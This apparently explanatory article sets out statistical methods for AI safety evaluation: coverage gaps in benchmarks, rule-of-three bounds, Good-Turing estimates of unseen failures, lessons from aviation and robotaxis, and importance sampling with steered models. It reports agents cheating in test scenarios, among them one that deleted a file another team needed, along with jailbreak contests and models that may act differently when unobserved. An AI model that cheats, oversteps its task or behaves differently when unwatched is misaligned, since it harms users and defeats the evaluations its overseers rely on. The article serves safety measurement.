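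Finally, gaps can appear during a test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Grok-3 to reword 313 harmful requests. It refused four, all related to biosecurity, so that part of the study covered only 309. When Emmerson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a grader, it refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. These numbers are small, but a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous material, so evaluators should list every case that a tool refused to write or grade.

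### Comparing languages and users

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the largest public safety benchmarks. Its official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, spread over 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the ordinary safety tests are available in English, French and Chinese, but the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, are available only in English.

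Twelve hazards, three languages and two kinds of test make 72 combinations, and the 24 that use jailbreak prompts in French or Chinese were not tested. A good grade in French therefore shows only how safely a model responds to ordinary prompts. This matters because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that jailbreak prompts reduced the safety of every model tested on AILuminate.

Many more languages have no tests at all. Ethnologue's 2025 estimates give English, Mandarin and French about 3 billion speakers combined, including second-language speakers, so at least 5 billion people speak none of the three. For a particular product, the best comparison is its own traffic. Suppose 55% of a chatbot's conversations are in English, 5% in French, 5% in Chinese and 35% in other languages. If ordinary requests are tested in all three languages but jailbreaks only in English, the excluded share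 is 35% for ordinary requests and 45% for jailbreaks.

For deliberate misuse, even 45% is too optimistic, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. A language with 0.1% of the traffic could then matter as much as English.

The same comparison is needed for users. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can change how a model treats people, so a benchmark in standard English does not test how the model treats people who write in other dialects, even though its row for English looks full.

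### What the number of cases can rule out

A category with a few test cases is only slightly better than an empty one. By the rule of three, *n* clean tests can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. This table applies the exact version to the tests above, supposing that a model passed every case:

| Cases | Number | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN questions in the six popular benchmarks | 17 | 16% |
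| Gray Swan's scenarios for cheating | 25 | 11% |
| Average risk in the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues | 297 | 1.0% |
| Average hazard in AILuminate, one language | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| All of AILuminate, one language | 12,000 | 0.025% |

These are the best possible results for each test, since the rule assumes independent and realistic cases.

The last two rows show how far the failure rate in one category can be from the overall rate. Suppose a model gives 60 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.38% to 0.64%. If all 60 are in one category of 1,000 prompts, the failure rate in that category is 6%.

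MLCommons reduces this problem by grading each hazard separately as well as giving an overall grade. The five grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent" and depend on the share of unacceptable answers, generally compared with the results of reference systems. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models have received "Good" or "Very Good". But a reader can't calculate an interval from a grade alone. The same failure rate is also less certain for a single hazard than for the whole test, because each hazard has fewer prompts. Five bad answers to 1,000 prompts are again a rate of 0.5%, but the interval now runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. If a hazard has 20 subtypes with 50 prompts each, a subtype with no bad answers could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

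System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, can be even harder to check because they often leave out exact counts, as Kaur's review suggests.

Gray Swan's cheating rates need a different calculation because each is an average over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

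More runs of the same scenarios would give a more precise cheating rate for those scenarios but little information about new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average rate, 0.8%. It could have cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Adding a single scenario in which it always cheated would raise the average to 4.6%.

An evaluator who wants to know how many kinds of situation lead to cheating should count scenarios instead of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra must have cheated in at least one of the 25 scenarios. Even if it was only one, the interval for the share of such scenarios in which it sometimes cheats runs from 0.1% to 20%, so 25 scenarios are too few to show that cheating is rare in general. The tracker can still show large differences between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the choice of scenarios is unlikely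 to explain a gap that large between it and Astra.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models' output is usually partly random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. To see how often this happens, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks.

The researchers first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word. They then collected 10,000 random answers to each and used another model to judge which were harmful:

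| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe when tested with one answer per request, but repeated sampling reveals a large difference. It can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first produced harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

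The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so a request counts even if only 0.01% of its answers were harmful. The comparison also changes both the number of answers and how they were generated, since the single answer was greedy and the 10,000 were random. Part of the increase could therefore appear with even one random answer.

Errors by the judge matter more with so many answers per request. If a model were perfectly safe but the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would still seem to get a harmful answer. The judge was probably better than that here. Only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests were counted as getting a harmful answer, so if false alarms were spread evenly, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The same rate would explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74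 percentage points, but false alarms could be more common for Llama if the judge makes more mistakes on its style of refusal.

These are small models without step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages don't carry over to today's leading systems.

The best number of answers to collect per prompt depends on what the test is meant to measure. To estimate the average failure rate over many kinds of request, 10,000 different prompts with one random answer each are better than 100 prompts with 100 answers each, because failure rates differ between prompts. Collecting many answers to the same prompt is better for finding out whether a particular dangerous request ever succeeds.

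Testers also need repeated answers to the same wording to tell the effect of wording from chance. Emmerson and colleagues tested each question in five altered forms, four of them rewordings and one a longer simulated scenario. When they counted only the worst of the five results, the scores of the 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. The fall may reflect sensitivity to wording, but chance alone could produce one that large. A model that gives a safe answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would give five safe answers in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a fall of 31 points. The alterations also changed the underlying harm in about 17% of the cases that a human checked. Giving the model the original wording five times would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

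However, wording can have a very large effect. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer less than once in a million times when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one ordinary rewording of the question, they estimated a rate of 19%. This was the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so it is not typical, but it shows why testers can infer little about one wording from even a million safe answers to another.

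Attackers can also try again. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time. Someone who made 15 independent attempts, each with an attack drawn at random from the same pool, would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. Someone who repeated one attack 15 times would succeed less often on average, because some attacks almost never work.

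### Estimating the types of failure nobody has found

The first four steps can only find gaps that the evaluator can name. To estimate what else is missing, an evaluator can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. Ecologists now use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen.

The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next test case shows a type of failure not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate is

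unseen mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of attempts)

Suppose testers make 10,000 independent attempts and sort the failures into types, and 18 types appear exactly once. The estimate is 18 / 10,000, or 0.18%.

This works because the order of the attempts doesn't matter if they are independent, so any of the 10,000 was equally likely to come last. The last attempt would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had shown that type, which is true of 18 attempts. The chance that the last attempt reveals a new type is therefore 18 in 10,000, and the chance for the next attempt is almost the same.

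The estimate has its own margin of error. If another eight types appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.29%. The same two counts give a rough minimum for the number of types still to find, through a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 18² / (2 × 8) ≈ 20

The missing types are probably all rare, because a failure that happened in 0.18% of attempts would already have appeared about 18 times. If each missing type had a probability of one in 100,000, there would be 180 of them.

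If the testers find no failures, no type of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, and the evaluator should use the rule of three instead.

The result also depends on how the evaluator defines a type. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports into categories chosen in advance, and the rarest category with a published count, hidden backdoors, has 15 reports. A Good–Turing estimate from the published counts would be zero, because none of these categories has exactly one report. But 43.1% of the reports are labeled "other misalignment", where any new type of failure would probably end up. An evaluator would have to read those reports and divide them into specific types before using the formula. Even then, the result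 would describe future posts rather than how often agents misbehave, because people choose what to post online.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a Good–Turing estimate to explain why language models make false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate on a certain day, which a model can't work out from anything else. A model with well-calibrated probabilities must make up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. Their result concerns missing facts, but a red team could apply the same formula to the failures it finds if it recorded the type of each one.

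### Why the estimate fails when testers learn

The formula requires independent attempts, but red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) learn from each success. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke through the models' safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each. Many of those breaks were probably variations on something that had already worked.

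This can distort the estimate in either direction. If testers repeat a successful attack, its type no longer counts as seen once and each repeat adds to the number of attempts, so the estimate falls even though nobody has tested anything new. If a contest pays only for original attacks, testers will produce many types that appear once, and the estimate may be far above the rate at which ordinary users would meet new failures.

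Software testers have studied this problem in *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species, so that testers can use Good–Turing to estimate the chance of finding something new. This works well if the fuzzer generates every input in the same way. But many modern fuzzers save any input that reaches a new part of the code and create variations on it, much as a red-teamer builds on a promising prompt.

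Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates of remaining risk are much too low when a fuzzer learns as it runs. The fuzzer gets better at reaching a given bug, but the estimate also relies on inputs from before it had learned. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. The researchers propose corrected estimates for fuzzers, which follow known rules, but the same corrections may not work for thousands of people who share tips.

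A red team can let people explore freely at first, then fix a method for generating prompts and use it to draw a fresh random sample. A Good–Turing estimate from that sample is valid, but only for prompts generated by the same method.

The calculation can also count testers instead of attempts. If 50 people work separately and 30 types of failure are each found by just one of them, then one more similar person would find about 30 / 50 = 0.6 new types on average. Each person can learn from their own attempts, as long as they don't learn from one another. A contest with a public forum or a leaderboard of successful attacks would break that condition.

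Neither option helps if the organisers decide beforehand which failures count. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants tried 1.8 million times to provoke 44 specific harmful behaviours in 22 models, and succeeded 62,000 times. Such a contest can find many new ways to cause those 44 behaviours, but provoking any other harmful behaviour would not count as a success.

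### How much catastrophic behaviour lies outside the tests

None of these figures measures the share of catastrophic behaviour that testing has missed. When 0.4% of questions concern loss of control, it doesn't follow that tests cover 0.4% of the ways to lose control, or that 99.6% of the danger remains. Calculating the share missed would require a complete list of catastrophic behaviours and the probability of each, which nobody has.

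The unseen mass comes closer because it is a probability, but it counts a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million attempts. That failure would contribute 0.00001 percentage points to the unseen mass of 0.18% in the example. The 10,000 attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, so the estimate would almost certainly be the same whether or not the failure existed.

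The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a model behaves differently when it has real access to a company's servers, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it, no number of ordinary test prompts will reveal that behaviour. The behaviour has zero probability in the test, so it adds nothing to the unseen mass.

The figures are better evidence of gaps than of safety. A high unseen mass is a good reason to keep testing, but a low one does little to rule out catastrophes. A category with no cases is a definite gap in that test. If an evaluator had only the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied, the correct entry for evading human oversight would be "not tested". The entry for CBRN weapons, with 17 questions, would be "unresolved" for any tolerable failure rate below 16%, even if the model had passed all 17.

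## Setting an upper bound on a failure that testing never showed

An untested category also limits what an evaluator can claim about the system as a whole. The overall failure rate is a sum over all strata:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tests represent 98% of its use. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that 98% is at most about 0.1%. The tests contain no information about the other 2%, where the chatbot might fail every time. The upper bound for all use is therefore

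0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% = 0.098% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

The untested 2% accounts for 95% of that total. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower the bound only from 2.10% to 2.01%. An evaluator who reports 0.1% for the whole chatbot assumes that the untested uses are as safe as the tested ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest treating any assumption in a safety argument the same way. The engineer estimates how often the assumption holds and, to be conservative, counts every case where it doesn't hold as a failure.

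The 98% is itself an estimate. If the evaluator got it by reading 500 logged conversations and finding ten of a kind the tests don't cover, the true share of such conversations could be as high as 3.4%.

### What would lower the figure

A failure rate of 100% in the untested part is usually far too pessimistic, but a lower figure needs either data or an assumption:

| What the evaluator knows or assumes about the untested 2% | Upper bound for all use |
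|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.10% |
| It fails at most 10% of the time | 0.30% |
| It passed 30 tests without a failure | 0.29% |
| Its failure rate is at most ten times the bound for the tested part | 0.12% |
| The developer blocks these uses completely | 0.10% |

Thirty tests in the right place lower the bound much more than 27,000 extra tests of the uses already covered.

If even thirty tests are impossible, the evaluator can compare failure rates across the strata that do have results. Suppose the untested uses are conversations in rare languages, and the model fails three times as often in the worst of 20 tested languages as it does on average. This gives some support to the assumption that the failure rate in the untested languages is at most ten times the average. But the untested languages are not a random selection. A language with little written text gives developers less to train on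 and evaluators less to test with, so the model may be weakest in the languages missing from the test. The evaluator should publish the bound both with and without this assumption.

Blocking a use also requires evidence that the block works. If the block lets through 5% of the conversations it is meant to stop, those make up 0.1% of all use, and the upper bound on the failure rate roughly doubles to 0.2%.

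### Adding severity

A failure rate counts a bad recipe and instructions for a nerve agent as one failure each. To give grave harms their proper weight, the evaluator can multiply each stratum's contribution by the harm of a typical failure:

possible harm = share of use × upper bound × harm per failure

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are about dangerous chemistry, and the evaluator judges that one failure there does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary failures. If this stratum hasn't been tested, the one such conversation in every 1,000 could fail, doing as much harm as 1,000 ordinary failures. Everyday requests make up 90% of use, but because they have passed thousands of tests without a failure, they could do only as much harm as one ordinary failure over the same 1,000 conversations.

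The factor of 1,000 is a judgement, so the evaluator should set it before seeing the results and check whether 100 or 10,000 would change the priorities. The same factors can set the limits on failure rates. If 1% is tolerable for ordinary failures, the limit for dangerous chemistry is 1,000 times lower, or 0.001%.

In the example, the evaluator now runs 500 more tests in the part that the first 3,000 missed. This is the full report, with harm measured in ordinary failures:

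| Stratum | Share of use | Harm per failure | Limit | Failures | Upper bound | Possible harm per 1,000 conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 1 | 1% | 0 of 2,755 | 0.11% | 1.0 | Passes |
| Medical questions | 8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0 of 245 | 1.2% | 9.7 | Unresolved |
| Rare languages | 1.5% | 1 | 1% | 12 of 200 | 9.5% | 1.4 | Fails |
| Voice calls | 0.4% | 1 | 1% | No tests | 100% | 4.0 | Not tested |
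| Dangerous chemistry | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 9.9 | Unresolved |

Rare languages fail because even the lower end of their 95% interval, 3.1%, is above the limit. The original clean run leaves medical questions unresolved because only 245 of its 3,000 tests were medical. Resolving them would take about 3,000 clean medical tests, and dangerous chemistry would need about 300,000 clean tests.

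### What clean tests cost

By the rule of three, setting an upper bound of one in a million on a failure rate takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. To allow for a single failure and still claim one in a million, the evaluator has to plan for 4.7 million tests from the start.

A system whose true failure rate is below the limit can easily fail the test. If the true rate is one in two million, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate has to be about one-thirteenth of the limit.

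It is feasible to run three million tests on a chatbot. If each answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can produce them in about eight hours, though checking the answers takes more work. An AI agent that works on each task for eight hours is much harder to test, because 1,000 copies would need 2.7 years to complete three million tasks.

### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a critical system that barely met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

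Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first one failed. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

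Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took a program from an earlier experiment and fitted a trend to the drop in its failure rate as engineers removed bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

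Butler and Finelli describe one exception, in which a system receives only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. The testing then takes about 16 months. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't run inputs that much faster than they arrive in real use. Chatbots are closer to the exception because developers can run so many copies, but a popular chatbot may answer more questions in a day than its testers ever asked.

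### Even odds after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long clean record implies about the future. They start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, a failure rate λ (lambda) gets a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), which is the probability of such a clean run at that rate. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these weights gives

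P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Its chance of getting through the next 10,000 is 9%. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an engineer would need 99,000 hours without a failure. The formula works almost identically for a count of tests, so after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the chance of none in the next 3,000 is about one half.

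Regulators have responded by relying less on testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation standard that sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could give enough confidence in the number. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety systems. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

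Adding a second safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two failure rates. If a model and a separate monitor each miss one attack in 1,000, the pair would miss one in a million only if their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several of these programs together improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. An AI monitor may fail on the same prompts as the model it watches, so the evaluator has to test the two together.

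### Starting from a prior belief

The even-odds result is Bayesian, so it depends on the starting assumption about the failure rate, called a *prior*. The choice of prior can matter more than the tests. These are 95% upper bounds after the same 3,000 clean tests:

| Prior | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All failure rates are equally plausible | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard default that gives extra weight to extreme rates | 0.064% |
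| All rates equally plausible, plus 10,000 clean tests of an earlier version, each worth a tenth of a new test | 0.075% |
| The same, with the earlier tests counted in full | 0.023% |
| A 50% chance that the system never fails; otherwise all rates are equally plausible | 0% |

The first prior gives almost exactly the rule of three. The last gives an upper bound of zero after 18 clean tests, because the analyst is then 95% sure that the system never fails. Few people would accept that conclusion about a chatbot, and since the arithmetic is correct, the problem must be the prior.

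Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but that engineers have tested for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the engineer concludes that the system meets the requirement. But under the engineer's prior, the system already had a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the test raised that chance only to 50%.

A developer's good record can justify a somewhat stronger prior. If a development method has produced a safe system *n* times out of *n*, and the analyst started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system will be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which still leaves an 8% chance that the next system will not be safe. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the last ten.

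An evaluator who reports a Bayesian bound should also report the prior, the bound from the new tests alone, and the bound a sceptic's prior would give.

### What self-driving cars can claim in 2026

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these arguments because companies have now driven the miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far the cars would have to go. Human drivers in the US had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, the requirements were:

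| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, if there are no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If nobody had died in a crash with one of its cars, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly RAND's rate for human drivers. A single death would raise the required mileage from 275 million to 435 million. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how the death rates alone compare.

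The human rate has also changed. It was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and about 224 million miles without a death would be enough to match that. But neither national figure is a fair comparison, because both include rural roads and snowstorms, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo itself advises against using a national average. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, so there are fewer people in them to hurt.

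The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have on the same streets, and its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a crash rate 68% lower than for human drivers, counting all crashes above a minimum severity.

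Results for single cities can still mislead. Waymo's charts include only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, and they show a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The data therefore don't establish that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, although its results there for less severe injuries are clearly better. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but it had driven 67 million miles there, so the upper bound is 0.045 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.15.

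A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects to RAND's assumption of a fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's fleet drives less than that, about 4 million miles a week, and would need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion miles. But the 11 billion figure assumes the cars are only 20% safer than human drivers. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of proving that they cause fewer, and Waymo could reach that total in a year and a half.

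RAND's main conclusion was that developers couldn't do enough test-driving to prove a low death rate before they let the public ride, and this has held up. Waymo got its evidence by carrying passengers for years, starting long before anyone could measure its death rate. An AI developer who relies on deployment for the same kind of evidence about a catastrophic failure accepts the risk of that failure in the meantime.

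### When the count is no longer valid

Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND's calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo keeps releasing new software, so its 271 million miles were driven by many versions. This matters little for common crashes, because the data would soon reveal a bad update. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison, over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That reduction is now 82%. But an update that made deaths more likely could go unnoticed for tens of millions of miles.

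Strictly, any change to an AI system restarts the count of failure-free tests, whether the developer retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a worse fault, and that the only apparent way to be confident it hasn't is another long run without failures. An evaluator can give the old tests partial credit, as in the table of priors, but there is no formula for how much to discount them. The right discount depends on how similar the two versions are, which is hard to measure.

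Passing every test can also be weaker evidence if the developer used the same tests to choose which version to release. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If a developer trains ten such models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes and can be released. The same problem arises if a developer fixes each failure and repeats the same 300 prompts until all of them pass. In both cases, the final version needs new tests.

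Finally, the tests may be too similar to one another. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 300 prompts, each in ten wordings. A common formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is

3,000 / [1 + (10 − 1) × *r*]

where *r* is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same prompt. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 545, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. If *r* is 1, they are worth 300 and the bound is 1%. A completely clean run can't show which value is right, because estimating a correlation requires some failures. Unless earlier tests provide an estimate, the safe choice is to count the 300 prompts.

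## Measuring rare failures with importance sampling

A run of tests without a failure gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. After 30,000 such tests, the true rate could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. To distinguish between such rates, for example to check whether an update made a dangerous answer rarer, an evaluator has to observe some failures and estimate how often they happen.

### What direct sampling costs

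In *direct sampling*, the evaluator collects answers from the model and counts the failures. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* answers, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of the rate itself, is about

1 / √(*np*)

The expected number of failures is *np*, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator has to collect and judge about a million answers to find that many. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the same precision requires about 100 billion answers for a failure that happens once in a billion.

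### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* gets more failures out of fewer answers. The evaluator draws answers from a *proposal*, an altered version of the model that fails often, and multiplies each failure by its *importance weight*:

weight = probability of the answer under the real model / probability of the answer under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

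Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the proposal gives it half the time. The answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 100 answers from the proposal contains that answer about 50 times, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

To see why this works in general, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of answer *x* under the real model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Then

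true rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The two sums are equal because *q*(*x*) cancels. The sum on the right is the average weight of answers drawn from the proposal, with harmless answers counted as zero. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true rate. This holds for any proposal that can produce every failure the real model can.

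The evaluator can calculate the weights exactly if they have access to the models' probabilities. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model does. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single answer would be enough to find it. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the rate, but a good proposal approaches the ideal by failing often and in the same ways as the real model.

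A formula from Yang and colleagues separates these two aims. Let *r* be the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and let *v* be the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. Then

(relative error)² = (1 − *r* + *v*) / (*r* × *n*)

For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Source of the answers | Answers needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| The real model (direct sampling) | 1,000,000 |
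| A proposal that fails 10% of the time, with equal weights | 900 |
| A proposal that fails half the time, with equal weights | 100 |
| The same, but the weights' standard deviation equals their average | 300 |
| The same, but the standard deviation is ten times the average | 20,100 |

If half the answers failed and their weights were nearly equal, about 100 answers would be enough to measure even a failure that happens once in a billion attempts.

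Weights are hard to keep equal because each one is the product of the two models' probability ratios at every token in the answer. If the ratio is 1.05 at every token of one 100-token answer and 0.95 at every token of another, the two weights differ by a factor of about 22,000.

### Steering a copy of the model

Angell and colleagues, who collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, also developed a cheaper way to estimate the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one answer to a given prompt is a failure. It has four steps:

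1. **Build a family of altered copies.** *Steering* shifts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that it refuses less often. It requires no retraining, and the evaluator can choose how strong to make it.
2. **Keep the copies close to the original.** *Mixing* averages the copy's probabilities for the next token with the original's. *Switching* lets the copy write the start of an answer and has the original finish it. After the switch, the two probabilities are the same for every token, so the weight stops changing.
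3. **Choose one copy.** Each combination of steering strength, mixing share and switching point is a candidate. Using 10% of the requests, the evaluator draws answers from randomly chosen candidates and finds the failures. The *cross-entropy method* then selects the candidate with the highest total, over all these failures, of weight × log(probability of the failure under the candidate).
4. **Estimate.** The evaluator draws 1,000 answers to each request from the chosen copy, has a judge mark the failures, and averages the weights.

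The formula in step 3 gives a higher score to a candidate that makes failures likely, especially the failures that the real model produces most often. Scoring takes little compute because the evaluator can use the same answers for every candidate. The choice of candidate matters because stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the weights less equal. For every model tested, the selected copy had a lower error than the alternatives the researchers tried.

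The estimates from 1,000 weighted answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones, and in some cases 500 were enough, so the paper claims the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also tested it on harmless prompts that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

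A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 10,000 times that the table gives for an ideal proposal. But the comparison could not have shown a much larger saving, because the direct samples gave only imprecise estimates of the failure rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would contain about one failure per request, and the exact 95% interval for one failure in 10,000 samples is 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the direct sample.

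The lowest estimates are therefore unchecked. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling. The high estimates have better support. For each of 100 requests, the researchers found the rewording with the highest estimated rate. In 100 direct attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings.

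The researchers did not test models that reason step by step. The same formula applies to them, but each weight would be a product over the reasoning as well as the answer, so the weights would probably vary much more.

### When the proposal misses the usual failure

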